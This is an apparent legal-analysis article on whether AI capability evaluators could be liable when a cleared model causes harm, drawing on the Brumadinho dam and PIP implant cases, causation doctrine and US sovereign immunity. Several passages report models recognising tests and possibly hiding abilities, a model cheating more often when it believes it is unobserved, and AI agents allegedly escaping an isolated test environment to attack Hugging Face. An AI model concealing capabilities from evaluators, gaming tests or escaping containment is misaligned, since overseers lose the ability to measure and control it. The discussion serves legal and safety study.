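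Namba told police after the collapse that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD would sign, and that he had understood the question as a threat to TÜV SÜD's contracts. Another consultancy, Potamos, had calculated a factor of about 1.06 and lost its role in assessing the dam. According to a *Q&A* by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), Brazilian prosecutors say that Vale regularly took work away from certifiers whose results went against its interests. ECCHR, based in Berlin, supports the victims' families in their legal complaints.

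The dam collapsed on January 25, 2019. Many of the dead were mine workers. Some accounts put the death toll at 272 because they include two unborn babies.

Vale's investors also lost money, and regulators pursued Vale for that. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2022) accused it of manipulating safety audits since 2016, obtaining fraudulent stability certificates and misleading investors about its dams. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. Brazil's securities regulator fined Vale 86 million reais and one of its directors 27 million. ECCHR reported in February 2026 that appeals were still undecided.

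### TÜV SÜD's defense

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2021), it said it believed that its Brazilian division and Vale had complied with the laws and standards of the time. Brazilian rules then set no minimum safety factor for this calculation and left it to the engineers' judgment. The country's mining regulator made a minimum of 1.3 mandatory only after the collapse. This is a serious argument because the engineers had missed a figure that experts recommended but no law required.

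The company's chief executive, Axel Stepken, also said that "the operator is responsible for safety, and that is Vale," according to Insurance Journal's *German Firm Quits Safety Inspection Business Following Brazilian Dam Collapse* (2019). Vale controlled the site, and the engineers had included recommendations on drainage and monitoring with their work.

The cause of the collapse is also disputed. Brazilian police said in June 2019 that controlled explosions had taken place every day at a nearby Vale mine, and they had not ruled out that these contributed. Defendants in the criminal case call the collapse unforeseeable and blame drilling by the survey company Fugro, according to Particle News' *Federal Court Opens Hearings in Brumadinho Dam Collapse Case*. A panel that Vale commissioned found in 2019 that the dam had failed after slow internal movement and heavy rain weakened it, with no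 sign of an outside trigger, but a Spanish research center concluded in 2021 that drilling could have started the liquefaction. Proving that drilling was the trigger would not fully answer the claimants, because a small disturbance can be enough to collapse a dam with a low safety factor.

In Germany the parent company's further defense is that a separate Brazilian company signed the declarations. The claimants reply that the parent's own staff were involved.

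### The proceedings as of December 2026

**Criminal trial in Brazil.** State prosecutors charged 16 people and two companies in January 2020. Eleven of the accused had worked for Vale and five for TÜV SÜD, including a manager from Germany. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the case belonged in federal court, so it restarted in 2023. The main charge against the individuals is homicide with *dolo eventual*, which alleges that they foresaw that people could die and accepted the risk. Itabira Online reports that the court separated these charges from two environmental cases against Vale and TÜV SÜD.

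Hearings began on February 23, 2026, according to the regional federal court's chronicle, *Linha do tempo 2026* (TRF6, 2026). They are due to run until May 2027, after which the judge will decide whether the homicide case goes to a jury. Only 15 people were on trial at the start, because an appeal court had dropped the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, in March 2024. The Superior Court of Justice reinstated that case on April 7, 2026, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026). No court has convicted anyone, though the accused Brazilian engineers have lost their licenses.

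The families and the municipality of Brumadinho also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, Germany. At the first hearing, in September 2021, the claimants accused the company of evading its responsibilities (Hübner, 2021, *Germany's TÜV Süd "shirking responsibility" over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*). An attempt to settle failed that year. More than 1,500 claimants now seek about €600 million. The claimants' lawyers say each close relative is claiming around €680,000 (Pogust Goodhead, 2026, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*).

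The court scheduled hearings for December 2, 3 and 10, 2026, with two Brazilian engineers and a German one as witnesses. It mainly wants to know what data the German engineer had and whether he could have told from it that the dam was unsafe, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. His knowledge matters because the court has to decide whether the parent company shares responsibility for events in Brazil. The technical reports the court had ordered were still missing in late November, according to KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026).

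**Criminal investigation in Germany.** Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019. In May 2026 they said they expected to finish by the end of the year or in early 2027. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* reports that they had not brought charges as of December 1 and warns that the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029.

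The Munich judges have to apply Brazilian law, because EU rules generally refer them to the law of the country where the damage occurred. Brazilian environmental law makes polluters liable without proof of fault, and it defines a polluter as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for the damage. If the court treats a certifier as an indirect polluter, the claimants may only have to prove that the declarations contributed to the harm, not that the engineers were careless. AI evaluators face a similar uncertainty because people can use a model almost anywhere. An evaluator in London or Berkeley may have to defend its work under the law of a country it never considered.

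### Deceived by a client or pressed by one

| | PIP | Brumadinho |
|---|---|---|
| What the certifier assessed | A quality system and a design file | The calculated stability of one dam |
| What it knew | PIP concealed the silicone, but courts disagree about warning signs | Its engineers had calculated 1.09 and knew that experts recommended 1.3 |
| Main dispute about its conduct | Whether it should have investigated further | Whether 1.09 could justify the declaration |
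| Main defense | The client deceived it | It followed the rules of the time, and the operator was responsible |
| Result by December 2026 | Liable in France, no confirmed award in Germany | No judgment on liability |

A deceived certifier has a better defense, but the PIP litigation shows the limits of that defense. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a version of its model with the dangerous abilities suppressed, then releases a different version. The evaluator could say that it honestly tested what it received. That defense would be much weaker if the test model had answered far more slowly than the developer's documents described, or had failed at tasks the developer advertised, and the evaluator had not asked why. An evaluator can protect itself by requiring the developer to confirm in writing which version it supplied, and by checking a sample of results against the released model.

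TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated the safety factor themselves and then chose a lower minimum, so they could not say that Vale had hidden it from them. METR faced a different difficulty, because its estimates fell on both sides of Anthropic's threshold for AI research. An evaluator in that position can defend a range of answers if it reports the range. A precise result that falls short of the recommended level is harder to defend, particularly when the evaluator relaxes the criterion after its staff have predicted a failure.

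The Brazilian declaration gave the authorities only the conclusion that the dam was stable, and the figure of 1.09 remained in the technical work behind it. ECCHR notes that the authorities usually intervened only when a certifier reported a problem. A favorable conclusion therefore gave them no reason to look at the margin. An AI evaluator that fixes its criterion before testing, and publishes the measured result with its conclusion, gives readers a chance to object in time. It would also have a dated record to show a court that it did not change the criterion to suit its client.

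## A cleared model causes harm: proving that the evaluator's finding made the difference

TÜV Rheinland argued that extra checks might not have exposed PIP's fraud. An AI evaluator could make a similar argument about causation, because even a careless evaluator owes nothing if the claimant would have suffered the same harm anyway.

In the earlier example, an evaluator cut its hacking tests short and cleared the model, and a patient was later injured in an attack on a hospital's ventilators. Suppose that the attack came three months after the model's release, that a court values the injury at $20 million, and that the evaluator owed the patient a duty of care and breached it.

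The patient still has to prove both that careful work would have prevented the injury (factual causation) and that the injury is not too remote from the mistake (legal causation).

The patient must also show that the criminals used this model. Ramakrishnan points out that this is often difficult when anyone can download a model and run it privately. It is easier if customers reach the model through the developer's servers, which can keep logs. In this example, the logs show that the criminals used the model.

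### Would a careful test have found the ability?

The patient has an advantage over the Brumadinho families because what the evaluator tested may still exist. An expert can run the full test on a stored copy of the model, but only with methods that were available at the time of the evaluation. If the model succeeds repeatedly, the evaluator will struggle to argue that a longer test would have found nothing. The criminals' success is weaker evidence than it seems, since they may have spent months finding the right approach.

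The stored copy must also be the version that the evaluator received. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, May 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview a month after the model's launch. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. If a developer similarly improves a model after it is cleared, even a perfect test of the earlier version might not have revealed the ability.

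Models can also recognize that they are being tested, and might then hide what they can do. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

That figure does not show how often the model changed its behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A wrong description of the test shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. All six models did worse on the safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look safe.

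In another experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a sentence in the prompt said that the environment measured agents' behavior. The same sentence barely affected the model's predecessor. The author called the work very tentative.

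These experiments tested whether models behave well, not whether they conceal hacking skills, so they give an expert witness little basis for estimating how often a careful capability test would fail. Anthropic's figures have a similar gap. An analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

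Both sides could use this evidence. The evaluator could argue that the model would have hidden its ability from any test available at the time. If the court agreed, the claim would fail however careless the evaluator had been. The patient could answer that models' ability to recognize tests was a known problem by late 2026. In August, Anthropic's risk report had listed as a limitation that the problem might be more common than the company believed. A competent evaluator might therefore have disguised its tests, or compared results with and without obvious signs of a test.

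The patient can also argue that careful work, even if it would not have revealed the ability, might have led the evaluator to report that the test was inconclusive. The developer would then have had no clearance, and the parties would dispute what it would have done without one.

### Would the developer have held the model back?

If the developer's safety policy required extra safeguards for models above the threshold, a court would probably start by assuming that the developer would have added them after an adverse finding. The developer's response to earlier adverse findings could strengthen or weaken that assumption.

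The developer's managers will probably testify that they would have stopped the release if the evaluator had warned them. That answer shifts blame to the evaluator, and the opposite answer would mean admitting that they would have ignored a warning. A judge may therefore give their testimony little weight unless documents support it.

Two developers can also respond differently to models with similar abilities. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative costing more than $100 million to protect critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that, according to skeptics, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet OpenAI launched it. The patient therefore needs evidence that this particular developer would have waited, not just that a cautious company would have.

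### Would a delay have protected the hospital?

Holding the model back might only have postponed the attack. If the developer had needed one month to add safeguards, the criminals could still have had access to the model before the attack, and the court would have to decide whether the safeguards would have stopped them. If the developer had needed six months, the model would not have been available on the day of the attack.

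Without the cleared model, the criminals might have used another one. AISI found that two recent Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had hacking abilities close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

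These estimates help the patient, because the attack came only three months after release, when a downloadable equivalent probably did not exist yet. They would have helped the evaluator if the attack had come a year later. A rival's closed model might have been available sooner, but the evaluator would need some evidence beyond similar benchmark scores that these criminals could have obtained it and used it to carry out this attack.

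A clearance also becomes outdated as models improve. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. A developer that relied on an old clearance for a much-improved model would have trouble blaming the evaluator for harm the model caused.

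### Does the crime break the chain?

A deliberate crime sometimes relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, however, a third person's crime does not prevent liability if the likelihood of that crime made the defendant's conduct negligent. The patient could rely on this rule because the evaluator was testing the model's usefulness to hackers.

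An English court applied similar reasoning in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator working alone in a house went out without locking the door, and a thief stole jewelry. The court held the decorator liable because the reason he should have locked the door was to keep thieves out. An AI evaluator is less directly connected to the crime, since the developer decided to release the model, and an English judge might give considerable weight to that difference.

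*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should answer for misuse of their models, by comparison with nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. The comparison gives less support to a claim against an evaluator, because a plant operator controls the site, while an evaluator usually cannot secure or withdraw a model.

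Courts are considering a related question about developers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes several cases over whether conversations with the chatbot contributed to violence by its users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state's June 2026 suit includes a negligence claim and cites an accused gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT. A ruling that such crimes do not break the chain of causation for OpenAI would help the patient, but only against the developer, which is one step closer to the harm than the evaluator.

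### Why 60 percent and 70 percent are not enough

In most civil cases, a claimant has to prove that the defendant's mistake more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that careful testing would have found the ability. If it had, there is a 70 percent chance that the developer would have held the model back, and this would certainly have prevented the attack. The chance that careful testing would have saved the patient is:

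0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The patient loses because the whole chain is less likely than not, even though each step is more likely than not. If the delay had only an 80 percent chance of preventing the attack, the probability of the whole chain would fall to about 34 percent.

New evidence can change the result quickly:

| Evidence | Careful test finds the ability | Developer then holds the model back | Both |
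|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone retests the model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| The stored model repeatedly succeeds in a full test | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| The same retest, but emails suggest that the release date was fixed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

With the second step at 70 percent, the patient needs the first to exceed about 71 percent. The retest could therefore decide the case.

Judges and juries rarely multiply probabilities like this. A jury that considered the steps separately might accept both and find for the patient. English judges often treat a fact as certain once the claimant has proved it more likely than not, which could have the same effect. But causation is a single requirement, and the evaluator's lawyers would insist that the whole chain must be more than 50 percent likely.

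### Claiming for a lost chance

The patient could argue instead that the evaluator took away a 42 percent chance of avoiding the injury and should pay 42 percent of the damages, or $8.4 million. Some US states allow this kind of claim in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld damages for a man whose doctor had failed to diagnose his stomach cancer. The jury had put his original chance of survival at 37.5 percent and full damages for his death at $875,000, so the award for the lost chance was $328,125. The court limited its ruling to medical malpractice. In 1991, a California appeals court rejected such a claim even against doctors.

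The House of Lords also rejected damages for a lost chance, by three votes to two, in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had wrongly dismissed a lump as harmless, and the delay reduced the patient's chance of surviving for ten years from 42 percent to 25 percent. He received nothing for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived that long even without the delay. Baroness Hale pointed out that paying for lost chances would hurt some claimants, since a person who showed a 70 percent probability that negligence caused the harm would receive only 70 percent of the damages rather than all of them.

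English law is more generous when the loss is financial and depends on what somebody else would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors failed to warn a client about a gap in a contract. The client had to prove that it would probably have tried to renegotiate, but only a real and substantial chance that the other side would have agreed. A business to which the evaluator owed a duty of care might use this rule for the developer's decision. If it proved that careful testing would probably have found the ability, it could seek 70 percent of its loss, while the brain-damaged patient might get nothing on the same evidence.

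There is a good argument for proportional damages here. If evaluators' mistakes regularly had a 42 percent chance of making the difference, the ordinary rule would leave all the victims without compensation, although careful work would have saved 42 in every 100. Evaluators would also have less financial reason to be careful. Under proportional damages, however, evaluators could face claims after almost any attack, including many they could not have prevented, and the percentages would often be little more than guesses.

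### Substantial factors and missing evidence

California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. This test allows for several causes, so the evaluator could not escape liability just because the criminals and the developer contributed more. But under the state's standard jury instructions, conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the 42 percent case would still fail.

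The main exception covers two causes that operate together when either would have been enough alone. It might apply if the criminals had run two models at once and either could have completed the attack. It does not easily cover a second model that they could have used but did not.

In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that clients who sued their lawyers over a business deal had to show that they would have obtained a better result without the lawyers' mistakes. A court could easily require people who sue an evaluator to show that they would have avoided the harm without the evaluator's mistake, which would make their case harder to prove.

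The patient might do better by asking the court to make the evaluator disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son had drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign required by law. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. An evaluator that stopped a test early and deleted its logs would have created a similar gap in the evidence. However, *Haft* involved a breach of a safety statute, so the patient's argument would be stronger if a law required the test.

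### What the clearance was for

A professional is not responsible for every loss that follows from bad advice. Suppose the developer pays the patient and sues the evaluator in England to recover the money. The court would follow the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021) and look at the purpose of the evaluation.

Manchester Building Society, a small mutual lender, used long-term contracts called interest rate swaps to protect its mortgage business against changes in borrowing costs. From 2006, its auditor, Grant Thornton, wrongly advised it that it could apply hedge accounting, a method that hid swings in the value of these contracts. When Grant Thornton discovered the mistake in 2013, the society had to restate its accounts and no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator. It ended the swaps early, which cost it more than £32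 million.

Two lower courts held that Grant Thornton was not liable for that cost, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It asked what risk the advice was meant to guard against and whether the loss came from that risk. The society had wanted to know whether it could use hedge accounting and still meet its capital requirements. The loss came from its inability to do so, so Grant Thornton was liable. The court then halved the damages because the society had pursued its business model too ambitiously.

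An evaluator's purpose may be just as clear. In the example, the developer wanted to know whether the model's hacking ability required extra safeguards, and the patient's injury came from hacking. As under *Dekens*, harm from a poison made with the model would fall outside the purpose of a hacking test, even if an adverse finding on hacking would have delayed the release and prevented the poisoning.

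Judges can check this result by asking whether the harm would still have happened if the advice had been correct. If the model had been too weak to hack the hospital, the attack would not have happened. But a model weak at hacking could still have helped with the poison. The UK Supreme Court treats this test as a cross-check and gives priority to the purpose of the advice.

*Khan v Meadows*, decided on the same day, shows how much money can depend on this distinction. A doctor's mistake left a woman unaware that she carried the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with haemophilia and also had autism, which was unrelated. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia, so the mistake was a factual cause of the costs of both conditions. The court awarded her £1.4 million for the haemophilia rather than £9 million for both conditions, because she had consulted the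 doctor only about haemophilia.

### Dividing the damages

If the patient proves causation, the court has to decide who pays. Shares of damages depend mainly on how serious each party's fault was. The 42 percent figure doesn't affect those shares, because it measures the chance that the evaluator's mistake made a difference.

Suppose a California jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the criminals, 35 percent to the developer and 15 percent to the evaluator. The $20 million in damages consists of $12 million for economic losses, such as medical care and lost earnings, and $8 million for pain and suffering. Under California law, each defendant is liable to the victim for all the economic damages, but only for its own share of the rest. The patient could collect up to $13.2 million from the evaluator, which is the full $12 million plus 15 percent of the $8 million.

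An evaluator that paid this could ask the developer to contribute. If nobody can find the criminals, the two would normally divide the economic damages in proportion to their fault, or 70 to 30:

| | Economic damages | Pain and suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $8.4 million | $2.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Evaluator | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Unpaid because the criminals are missing | $0 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |

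If the developer became insolvent, the evaluator could have to pay the whole $13.2 million. Several other states would limit the evaluator's liability to 15 percent of the total damages, or $3 million. In England, the developer and the evaluator would each be liable to the patient for the full $20 million, and the court would divide the cost between them as it considered just. An indemnity or a cap in their contract might change these final shares.

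The developer's share of liability should grow if it withheld information. Suppose its staff had seen the model break into a test network and did not tell the evaluator. The evaluator could argue that it would have continued testing if it had known. It would also have a strong defense if the developer sued, because the developer could hardly claim that the clearance misled it about an ability its own staff had seen. The patient's claim could still survive if a competent evaluator would have found the ability without the developer's help.

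### California's suit against OpenAI

The closest pending case is against a developer. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days in July. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities, and they had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

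Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, as well as repayment of money, surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

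OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The company also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

In this case, OpenAI was running the tests itself, and its agents carried out the attack without a human criminal. No outside evaluator is a defendant, and the case does not depend on a mistaken clearance. The state can also seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law without proving that a particular person lost money, so it avoids much of the causal chain that the patient would have to prove.

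If the court decides that OpenAI should have foreseen its agents attacking another company, a later evaluator will find it harder to argue that a similar attack was unforeseeable. But the allegations about disclosure could help evaluators. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the state proves this, an evaluator without subpoena power could more plausibly argue that careful questions would not have uncovered what a developer chose to withhold.

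## When the evaluator is a government institute

A government institute might also have cleared the model that criminals used against the hospital. CAISI, the US institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work carries the old name. A patient who sued over the institute's clearance of the model would face obstacles that a suit against a private evaluator would not.

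### Suing the United States

The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946 gives up part of the US government's sovereign immunity. It makes the United States liable for its employees' negligence at work if a private person would be liable in similar circumstances under the law of the state where it occurred. The claimant must first demand a specific sum from the agency, normally within two years, and can sue if the agency refuses or does not answer within six months. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. A tester at CAISI is not personally liable for such negligence, because the United States replaces its employee as the defendant.

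In *United States v. Olson* (2005), injured miners blamed their injuries on careless federal mine inspectors. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to compare the inspectors with private people who carry out safety inspections, even though only governments inspect mines in this way. The patient would therefore rely on section 324A, as in a suit against a private evaluator.

The FTCA also has an exception for claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court has interpreted this to mean that a claim arises where the injury happened. If the model shut down ventilators in Ohio and Toronto, the patients in Toronto could not sue under the FTCA, even if CAISI had made its mistake in Maryland.

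### An aircraft certificate and a polio vaccine

The exception most likely to protect CAISI covers "discretionary functions", which are official decisions that involve a policy judgment. In July 1973, a fire broke out in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and most of the people on board died. The airline and victims' families sued the United States for certifying the 707 in 1958 even though the lavatory's waste bin allegedly did not meet a fire safety rule.

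The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). The aviation agency made manufacturers responsible for following the rules and checked only some of their work. The Court said the agency's duty was to promote air safety, "not to insure it". It held that the discretionary function exception protected both the decision to rely on spot checks and the inspectors' choices about what to check, because the agency had to balance safety against its limited staff and money.

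CAISI could make the same argument. Sexton (2026) says in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. A patient who complained that CAISI should have tested for longer would be challenging how it divided scarce resources among many models.

*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows when the exception does not apply. In 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralyzed. His family alleged that federal officials should never have licensed the vaccine or released the batch he received. Regulations required officials to obtain the manufacturer's test data before issuing a license. The Supreme Court held that the exception would not protect officials who had skipped this step, because they had no choice about it. The family also alleged that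 the agency had a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed. If so, officials had no choice about blocking a bad batch either. The Court let the suit continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

A court applying *Berkovitz* takes two steps:

1. It asks whether the employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribed a specific action, the exception does not protect an employee who failed to take it.
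2. If the employee did have a choice, it asks whether the choice was of a kind that can rest on public policy, such as weighing safety against cost.

In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court added that when the rules give an employee discretion, judges should presume a policy judgment, even if the employee never actually thought about policy. But the exception does not cover choices that have nothing to do with policy, such as the choices about speed and steering made by an official who drives badly on the way to a meeting.

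| CAISI's mistake | Did the rules leave a choice? | Could the choice rest on policy? | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tested for hacking but not for help with poisons, because it lacked staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It ran 80 attempts where its guidance suggested 200 | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| It ran 80 attempts where a regulation required 200 | No | Not relevant | No |
| A tester copied the wrong column of results into the report | Perhaps | Hardly | Probably not |

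Courts disagree most about technical judgments, such as choosing between two ways of prompting a model. The Ninth Circuit held in *Whisnant v. United States* (2005) that professional judgments about safety are rarely policy judgments. CAISI would reply that each extra experiment takes staff away from other work, so its choice is about allocating resources, as in *Varig*.

### What a mandatory protocol would change

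A mandatory test protocol would make CAISI easier to sue because a claimant could compare what the testers did with a specific instruction. Suppose a regulation requires 200 attempts with the model's safeguards removed, and CAISI stops at 80. The government could not argue that stopping early was a sensible use of money, because the regulation gave the testers no choice about the number of attempts. Polio victims won on this basis after *Berkovitz*, and in 1993 a federal appeals court upheld the government's liability because officials had approved vaccine that did not meet the regulations.

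The patient would still have to prove duty and causation. The patient could not prove causation if the ability would have appeared only on the 500th attempt, because CAISI would not have found it even by completing the required 200.

CAISI's evaluations are voluntary for developers, and no confirmed public protocol binds its testers. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. The administration finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the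 administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. An unpublished policy can also remove discretion under *Berkovitz*, so a claimant might have to sue before finding out whether such a policy exists.

In November, CAISI asked for comments on draft best practices for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a user could do alone. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22. Such recommendations would normally leave testers a choice, so ignoring them would not defeat the exception, although it might be evidence of carelessness.

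Making the evaluation compulsory would not be enough to change this. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI should have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but without the power to block them. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that several of the tests have no agreed method. If a statute ordered CAISI to evaluate hacking ability but didn't specify how, CAISI would still have wide discretion. Congress could expose it to more claims by specifying the method, but fixed tests become outdated quickly. An agency that wanted to avoid liability could also write "should" instead of "must" throughout its protocol.

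### Lost profits after a false alarm

The FTCA excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation, deceit, libel, slander or interference with contract rights, which are the kinds of claim a developer would bring if it lost money because of a false alarm from CAISI.

The main case on misrepresentation is *United States v. Neustadt* (1961). The Neustadts bought a house in Alexandria, Virginia, for $24,000 after seeing that the Federal Housing Administration had appraised it at $22,750. Unstable ground soon cracked the walls and ceilings. A trial judge found that the government's appraiser had been careless and awarded the couple $8,000, the difference between the price and the house's true value. The Supreme Court reversed the award, holding that the misrepresentation exception covers careless statements as well as deliberate lies. The Neustadts could not avoid the exception by suing over the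 inspection, because they had lost money by relying on its result.

The same reasoning applies to the 60-day delay considered earlier. If the developer held back its model because CAISI wrongly reported that the model had crossed a threshold, the developer relied on a false statement and lost money. If customers cancelled after reading the report, the developer's claim would be close to defamation or interference. In 1985 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. extended the interference exception to contracts that a furniture maker expected to win but did not yet have. The developer could prove a loss of $9.33 million and still recover nothing under the FTCA.

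Showing that the evaluator broke its testing protocol might not help a developer either. In March 1989, after an anonymous caller said that Chilean fruit contained cyanide, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found traces of it in two grapes and kept the country's fruit out of the United States for several days. Growers and importers alleged that the laboratory had botched the test. In *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States* (1995), a divided appeals court rejected their claims even assuming the laboratory had broken mandatory procedures. The court reasoned that the losses came from the FDA commissioner's decision to stop the fruit, which was a policy judgment. A developer would have the same problem if an official restricted its model because of a faulty CAISI test.

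The misrepresentation exception threatens the injured patient's claim less. The Supreme Court noted in *Neustadt* that misrepresentation had mostly concerned financial and commercial losses. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), it allowed a woman to sue the government for carelessly supervising the construction of her house, because her claim did not depend on a false statement. But some lower courts have applied the exception to physical injuries, and the government would probably argue that the patient's whole case depends on a false clearance.

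Developers have a better chance if they sue over a leak. The FDA once left a drug company's manufacturing secrets on its website for months. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the appeals court in Washington let the company's trade secret claim proceed because officials had no discretion to disclose the secrets. CAISI holds equally sensitive material, since developers often give it models with reduced or missing safeguards.

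### Asking a court to set the decision aside

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court cancel a federal agency's action if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but it does not allow money damages. The action must also be final and have legal consequences, and a CAISI report that only describes a model's abilities probably has none. This requirement defeated tobacco companies' challenge to a government report that classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer. A trial judge annulled much of the report in 1998, but an appeals court reversed him in 2002 because the report did not itself restrict anyone, even though it encouraged others to ban smoking.

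An order to suspend a model is easier to challenge, and a court would probably hear a challenge to an emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act. But export control law excludes most decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer challenging an export control order might have only constitutional arguments. Sexton describes one such order, a directive of June 12, 2026 that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. It followed another company's discovery of a way around the model's safeguards rather than a systematic evaluation, and the government later lifted it.

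Judicial review at least lets a developer ask why the agency acted. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). If documents showed that political pressure had changed a finding, a judge could treat an order based on that finding as arbitrary. The judge would normally send the matter back to the agency, possibly long after a 60-day delay had ended.

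### Claiming that the government took property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Unlike judicial review, a takings claim can win the claimant money, and it doesn't require proof of negligence. When a rule restricts property without seizing it, courts usually weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

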